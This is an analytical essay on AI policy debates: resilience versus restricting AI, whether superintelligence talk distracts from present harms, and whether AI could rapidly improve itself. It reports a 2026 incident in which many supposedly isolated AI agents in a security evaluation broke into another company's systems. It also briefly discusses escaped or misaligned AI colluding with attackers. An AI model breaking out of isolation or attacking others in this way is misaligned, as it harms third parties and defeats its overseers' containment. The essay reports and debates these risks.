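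They prefer resilience partly because a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers, but email filters and safer browsers can stop many of the attacks whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect every user, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

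AI Futures Project doubts that spreading control makes it easier to respond in an emergency. A government that wants to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This objection is fair when the authorities know whom they want to stop, but weaker when the damage comes from a fault that all the large banks share.

Thompson revived the argument in 2026 by accepting the normal-technology view of the economy but not its view of risk. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, summarise his position, AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, which justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release. They reply by identifying three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

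- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration.

These are matters of degree, and a measure needs a stronger justification if it has more of them or if something less restrictive would work. The test gives mixed results for measures in the current debate.

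| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Yes | Only companies that agree to it | Partly, if a president orders it |
| Sanders–Casar pause and ban | Yes | Yes for misuse; no if the developer's own system causes the harm | No, Congress would have to pass it |
| Emergency order against open models | Yes | Yes, developers and honest users | Yes |
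| Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | Yes | Yes, suppliers and honest customers | No, if a legislature requires it |

Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing low on the scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare. The second mark works best for misuse, where the criminal is clearly more to blame than the company that made the tool. It is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence, because a company whose system escaped control would be directly responsible for the result. The last row is a problem for them, since they recommend screening DNA orders as a form of resilience. The marks are therefore more useful for judging how strong the case for a measure has to be than for separating resilience from restriction.

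### Encryption, software flaws and synthetic DNA

Proponents of this view cite encryption as a warning against restricting a technology too early. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, so it limited exports of encryption software and proposed that the software include a "backdoor" for officials. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption is an easier case than AI, because it mainly protects its users and can't be used to shut down a power station.

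Tools that find flaws in software are a closer comparison, because they help attackers and defenders alike. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Such tools have for years been far better at finding flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which they could examine more closely than outsiders could. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has already absorbed one superhuman flaw-finding technology without extraordinary restrictions. They concede that the early internet was not safe. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage.

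Resilience against biological weapons means making them harder to produce, even for someone who has instructions. An attacker who got instructions from an AI system would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which works equally well whether the attacker used an AI system or a textbook. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers engineered diseases the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, and adds that governments could produce them too. Screening commercial orders would do little to stop a government with its own laboratories.

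### How much time restrictions would buy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. An attacker can start using a new model the day it appears, without having to persuade a committee or retrain staff. Hospitals, schools and small government agencies still have to budget for new defences and install them. The slow adoption that makes AI's economic effects manageable therefore leaves these defenders exposed.

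Restrictions could give them time, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very little, because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They did not measure this lag, and their own argument about benchmarks is a reason to treat the estimate with caution. An open model might match a closed one's exam scores within months but take longer to match its reliability in a real attack. The lag could also be longer in biology than in programming.

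A short lag can still be useful. If defenders need *d* months to secure a system against a new capability, and restrictions keep that capability from attackers for *ℓ* months, the system is exposed for *d* − *ℓ* months, or not at all when *ℓ* is larger. For a hospital that needs 24 months, a six-month lag cuts the exposure only to 18. If better funding and preparation reduce *d* to nine months, the same lag cuts the exposure from nine months to three. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that resilience should come first, but it also supports keeping some restrictions while defenders catch up.

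Restrictions can hurt defenders as well. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to share open security tools. The Chinese models were evidently good enough to be useful, although the incident doesn't show how far behind they were.

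The same incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. No customer had asked for the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that letting agents reach the outside world is a kind of deployment, and that proper isolation is the sort of control they recommend. But a law that applied only to finished products would not have covered the attack.

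### Resilience against a better planner

AI Futures Project's strongest objection is that defenses that stop ordinary attackers may fail against a more capable one. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokingly divides computer users into those whose enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough for everyone else, but an agency with vast resources will find another way in. Spy agencies know this, so they also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which AI Futures Project compares to the problem of alignment. It adds that giving defenders their own AI would not help if those systems were misaligned too, because they might make a deal with the attacker.

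In a power cut, resilience means that the hospital starts its generator and engineers repair the grid. It is much less clear what resilience would mean against a system that could predict these preparations and disable the generator first. Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how much resilience would be enough, because they expect people with AI to be a match for any AI system. If they are wrong, part of their programme could make things worse, because they favour more competition and wider release of open models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but that would be difficult with open models because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

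The rest of the programme is much less divisive. Both groups support transparency rules, whistleblower protections, AI incident reporting and international cooperation. AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

Governments have done little even about the measures that people agree on. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In 2026 he and Kapoor were more critical, calling governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They could find no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why that is tempting, but would rather repair the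 ordinary process of making policy.

This weakens their case against restrictions, because it unfairly compares well-designed resilience with badly enforced nonproliferation. Speed also matters, because governments would have little time to improve if AI transformed society within a year or two. Narayanan told Persuasion that he disagrees with claims that it will. Ohm is broadly sympathetic and thinks the burden of proof belongs on people who say that AI is unlike any earlier technology. But he thinks the pair rely too much on resilience and focus too little on the few investors and companies that profit from AI, whose power governments could begin to limit today.

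## The case that superintelligence draws attention from present harms

Some critics of AI companies object to the debate about superintelligence because they think it serves those companies and neglects people whom AI already harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

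Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch named misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy among AI's present risks, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues. Other critics add deepfake pornography, the treatment of workers and AI's environmental harm. Campaigners in Britain opposed a discriminatory algorithm that officials used in processing visa applications.

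The critics make four claims that people often merge:

- Attention and money are limited, and talk of superintelligence diverts them from present harms.
- Such talk advertises the companies that build AI.
- It helps those companies shape the rules that govern them.
- It rests on an objectionable ideology.

Each claim could be true even if the others were false. For example, a company might attract investors by talking about superintelligence without making anyone less worried about biased software.

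### Competition for attention and money

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) as the British government was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They wanted safety research to continue in a "sociotechnical" form, which would study AI together with the people and institutions around it. They thought no other approach could limit either current or future dangers.

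The philosopher David Thorstad made a harsher complaint in a 2024 blog post. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, he argued that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible, which eases the pressure on them to fix the harms they cause. He also criticised people who work on existential risk for repeatedly favouring policies that hinder work on present problems.

A company that funds one team while cutting another is not necessarily moving money between them, since it might have made the cuts anyway. Lazar himself has pointed out that whether one cause crowds out another is an empirical question.

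### What survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were Americans, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

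Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how significant they would be if they happened.

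The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The figures in brackets are P-values, corrected for the number of tests. A P-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
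| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study was a better test because it had more participants, and each answered questions about every harm instead of one chosen at random. It found no drop. The first study suggests that existential headlines make people slightly more worried about immediate harms too. Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

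The article's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results justify. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments can't show what happens to budgets or legislation. A participant can rate two harms 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between them. The first two studies also asked people to rank risks, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings. The control group read nothing, so the experiments also don't test what happens when an editor prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased software. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of several years of news.

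*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but says they do not settle who sets the agenda or where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

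Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to distract many people from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public action. They find that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, even a campaigner who cares only about superintelligence has a practical reason to talk about present harms.

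### Evidence about funding and lawmaking

Swoboda and colleagues look for distraction in institutions. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone from present harms.

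Their evidence on lawmaking comes mainly from the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. For wider trends they rely on *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown while concern about existential risk rose, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding.

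These trends make a large diversion less likely but can't rule out a smaller one. Suppose funding for work on present harms rose from £10 million to £12 million in a year, but would have reached £15 million if nobody had been talking about superintelligence. The work would have lost £3 million even though its funding grew. To detect the loss, a researcher would need a comparison, perhaps between similar foundations or legislatures that took up existential risk at different times. News coverage raises the same difficulty. Hoes and Gilardi note, citing a study of British headlines, that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes, but a count of such stories doesn't show what newspapers would have printed instead.

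The claim that superintelligence draws attention from present harms is more plausible for parliaments and regulators than for charities. A donor who cares only about human extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, so their spending on superintelligence may take nothing from work on biased software. Legislators' time and the supply of officials who understand AI are harder to expand than funding.

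Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction claim largely unsupported but concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to focus on removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think this would achieve little. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. That affiliation may be relevant, though readers can check the paper's arguments for themselves.

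*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies more generally that concern about one danger usually adds to concern about others. That may be true of a worried citizen, but it may be less true of a committee that has to divide limited time among issues.

### Advertising and political influence

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published an article in 2023 whose title contrasted the "real harm" that AI causes with "end-of-humanity hype". The word "hype" implies that frightening claims help to sell the product. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that warnings about AI destroying humanity make flawed products sound impressive, because a system that could do so would have to be extremely powerful. It also argues that promises of AGI help companies raise money more directly, since investors will pay for computing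 power today if they expect it to lead to AGI.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also thinks AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By its account, he dismissed AI's harm to the climate, saying that people are bad at cooperating to stop climate change and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. This justifies a present harm with a hypothetical benefit. It can work even if people remain concerned about the harm, so surveys of public concern would not detect it.

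Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. This is a good reply to the claim that warnings attracted the money, but a weaker reply to the claim that promises did. AI Now Institute's historical example also concerns promises. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative because it hoped for military uses and feared Japanese competition. The programme attracted this money without predictions of human extinction, but it failed to deliver.

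The claim about regulation has several versions. The *Nature* editorial complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. AI Now Institute thinks the debate has shrunk to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down, which leaves out most questions about how people should use it. Its *Artificial Power* says the public should ask whether the unaccountable power of a company like OpenAI is good for society.

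Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. A company that exaggerated the danger of its own product would invite regulation. But a rule that applied only to some future superintelligence would cost the company nothing today, whereas a rule on biased hiring software might lose it customers.

The events of September 2026 support both sides. The White House accord let companies police themselves, much as the critics feared. But the Sanders–Casar bill, which came out of the same debate, would stop much of those companies' work and threaten some people in the industry with prison.

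Even if talk of superintelligence helps companies, the danger could still be real. A drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work. The profit is a reason to trust the company's word less. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would be dangerous. They also think a company would warn of the danger 60 percent of the time if it were real and 50 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise their estimate only to about 12 percent. If the company would be equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should fall only if companies are less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not.

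Other evidence then has to settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company, which makes his warnings harder to dismiss as marketing. On the other side, the AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is better evidence against the companies' claims than their motives are, although it concerns only one route to AGI and predates the models of 2026.

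### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres examine the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, not just companies' motives. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their thesis that the value system behind much of this pursuit is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

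TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanism aims to redesign human beings with technology, and Extropianism was an early organised form of it. Singularitarians expect runaway technological progress to transform the world, while cosmists hope that people will merge with machines. Rationalism here means an online movement for improving people's reasoning. Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives priority to the very distant future.

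Torres, who coined the acronym, explains the connection in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Early transhumanists included leading eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The later movements shared many members and a vision of a vast, technologically enhanced civilisation in space. AGI seemed the quickest way to achieve this, until some people began to fear that it would kill everyone. On this account, people who want to ban AGI and people who want to build it quickly have the same vision of utopia but disagree about how likely AGI is to cause extinction.

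Gebru and Torres also argue that discriminatory attitudes persist in these circles, citing a preoccupation with IQ and offensive statements by prominent members. Torres's examples include a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised when it came to light, though Torres considers the apology inadequate.

None of this shows whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped develop correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. The history matters more when judging what is at stake, because ranking possible futures by their inhabitants' intelligence is a moral judgement that others can reject. Torres also objects that longtermists compare the 1.3 billion people now in poverty with as many as 10⁵⁸ future digital people and conclude that the future should come first. But a person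 can fear extinction simply because it would kill the 8 billion people alive now.

The category is also very broad. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", which puts Yudkowsky and Sam Altman in the same group although they want opposite things. But the category leaves out many people who want to restrict superintelligence, such as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Jaiswal (2025) notes in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone pursuing AGI holds these views.

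Gebru and Torres's best argument is about testing and doesn't depend on their history of transhumanism. They call general-purpose models "unscoped", meaning that nobody has defined what the models are for, and argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Epic's sepsis tool performed badly, but hospitals could measure how badly because its purpose was clear. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with definite purposes. Prohibitionists such as Miotti, who also think that companies can't adequately test what they build, could accept much of this argument whatever they think about the origins of transhumanism.

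### Measures that both camps could support

The policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that the two camps cooperate through "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law. People reach such an agreement when they support the same measure for different reasons and set aside their deeper dispute. Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, did not have to agree on where human rights come from. These agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

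Stix and Maas think a united group of experts has more influence than rival factions. They cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems during the Cold War. These scientists kept to a few concrete goals, persuaded officials and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Stix and Maas suggest four areas of AI policy where the camps could work together.

| Measure | Reason based on present harms | Reason based on future AI |
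|---|---|---|
| Limits on military AI | Attacks on civilians for which nobody answers | Competition that pushes armies to give up control |
| Care in publishing research that others could misuse | Fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people | The spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Rules against AI-made disinformation | Damage to public debate | A society too confused to respond to a larger threat |
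| Limits on surveillance and covert influence | Loss of privacy and independence | A ruling group that could impose its values permanently |

The two camps already cooperate on military AI, where the Future of Life Institute has worked for years with activists and lawyers whose concerns are more immediate. Kasirzadeh's accumulative view of existential risk gives them another reason to cooperate, because on that view present harms could add up to a catastrophe.

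Some critics argue that superintelligence needs no separate effort because AI could destroy humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness or greed, that people already have reason to restrain. Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers who each behaved sensibly might still create something dangerous together. If that also counts as a human failing, the critics' claim is true of every technological disaster and gives little guidance. People would still have to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings mattered most.

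Another proposal is to treat both sets of concerns as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms, and the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on the overlap between the two. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris also said that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities.

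Neither camp was entirely happy. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". From the other side, the investor Mike Solana said in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that treating biased pictures and human extinction as one subject was a "purposeful confusion of terms".

Agreeing on a specific measure is more useful than agreeing on a name. Stix and Maas warn that a deal to "ensure responsible AI development" might achieve nothing, whereas a certificate that requires specific tests would bind developers. But choosing the tests can reopen the dispute. Both camps may want independent audits of new models, but an auditor with money for only one more test will have to choose between testing whether a model discriminates in hiring and testing whether it helps with biological weapons.

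## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

How much an auditor should spend on testing for future dangers depends partly on how quickly AI systems could become more capable. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than the average human. If it is true, people may have months or less to react. Superintelligence could still arrive if the hypothesis is false, but probably with more warning.

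### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow, because the machine's successor might be only slightly better or take decades to design. He made a better guess when he predicted that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

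The most careful version of the argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
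2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with a much slower process than Bostrom expected. Each premise also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. Because a ban counts as a defeater, prohibitionists can accept the whole argument. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

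Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He admits that AI researchers have long made optimistic predictions that failed.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an **extendible method**, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can improve the learning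 algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's frontier models come from machine learning, so premise 2 is easier to believe than it was in 2010, although extending the method has become very expensive.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. It relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

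Speed could partly make up for this. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design faster chips, run on them and finish the next design sooner. If each doubling of speed took the AI systems two years of subjective time, the doublings would take two calendar years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before speed became infinite, but AI systems might still end up thinking much faster than people.

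### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In the version of the hypothesis he criticises, intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth may be too slow for this, since at 2 percent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

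Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- **The claim is extraordinary**, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth usually levels off. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.
- **Good ideas become harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the careless fish first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
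- **Bottlenecks slow the whole process.** If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrinks to nothing and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
- **Physical limits** close off some routes. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best steady, linear gains in performance.

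The last point is the most interesting, but it depends on how people measure performance. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noted that changing the scale can make an explosion appear or disappear. Thorstad could reply that anyone who prefers the faster-growing scale should explain why it measures intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

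A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, disputes the demand for extraordinary evidence, citing research suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. On that view, expecting the pattern to continue is not extraordinary. But population growth once looked hyperbolic too, so a long-run pattern is only modest evidence that it will continue.

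### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom answer him

Thorstad then looks for arguments strong enough to overcome these doubts. Chalmers defends proportionality by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it concerns design ability, which is not the same as intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

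Bostrom made a more detailed argument in 2014. He described a system's rate of improvement as the design effort put into it ("optimization power") divided by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort each improvement takes. On this account, intelligence explodes if effort is high while recalcitrance stays low. Thorstad accepts some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as larger training datasets and faster hardware, but thinks they support only ordinary progress. For example, an AI system could read the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough. Thorstad agrees this is possible but says Bostrom gave no evidence for it.

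To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, partly because of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This undermines Bostrom's assumption, but whether it also rules out an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the research gets harder compared with how fast the researchers' abilities grow.

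### A simple model of the disagreement

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, and let *X* be all the research that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

*A* = *X*ʳ,

and that AI systems do the research, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to *A*. Each doubling of quality then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the researchers have also become twice as productive, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, it slows down.

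The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Research each doubling needs, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |
| 1 | Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

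At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and *A* becomes infinite after about nine years. No real system could do that, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and the model can describe only the start of an explosion.

Ideas become harder to find in every row, as Thorstad says, including the rows where progress accelerates. The same commenter on *Summary* objects that progress can speed up even though each doubling is harder than the last, provided that research output grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's argument rules out an explosion only if each doubling requires at least twice as much research as the one before.

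Moore's law, one of his main examples, doesn't meet that condition. Research rose 18-fold over 43 years while transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the last. That corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Chip progress didn't accelerate explosively because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the amount of chip research. The example therefore shows that falling research productivity is compatible with a high *r*, but it doesn't show that AI software has a high *r*.

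Bostrom's assumption was much stronger than he needed. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, each doubling needs no more research than the last, which is impossible for any finite value of *r*. Someone can reject his 18-month scenario, as Thorstad does, and still think an *r* of 1.2 is realistic.

### Current estimates

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate *r*, which they call the return to research, from two growth rates. Under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software is more efficient when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability.

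Neither rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling each year, while the total stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold. Suppose research effort as a whole triples each year. The published estimates of efficiency growth that they collect then imply these values of *r*:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
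|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, initial training only | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models, initial training only | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), initial training only | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), all methods | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), all methods | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These values are too rough to show whether *r* is above 1. The two highest come from estimates that count improvements beyond initial training, which is probably the better measure, but they differ by a factor of almost two. A company's total staff also includes many people who do no research, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

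Even a high *r* would not be enough today. The simple model assumes that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research done, but people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by how much extra research comes from more capable AI and by how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. The product has to exceed 1 for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more staff or computing power from outside.

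They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, and find that the loop could sustain an acceleration by itself only if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, which is 60 percent of what is needed. The loop is therefore too weak, but they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out an acceleration soon.

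The 9 percent figure could easily be wrong, because it comes from reported gains in AI engineers' productivity. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At 9 percent a point, a year's progress would make research more than three times as productive, which seems high for research as a whole, as opposed to programming alone.

### Computing power, experiments and data

The simple model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. A million copies of a brilliant AI researcher might produce ideas in an afternoon, then wait months for enough chips to test them. They might shorten the wait by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. One study of how far extra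 researchers can replace extra computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

Data could be another bottleneck. A model that has already learned from most of the good text on the internet may need new data that only people, laboratories or the wider economy can produce. Other researchers reply that much of the progress in algorithms consists of learning more from the same data.

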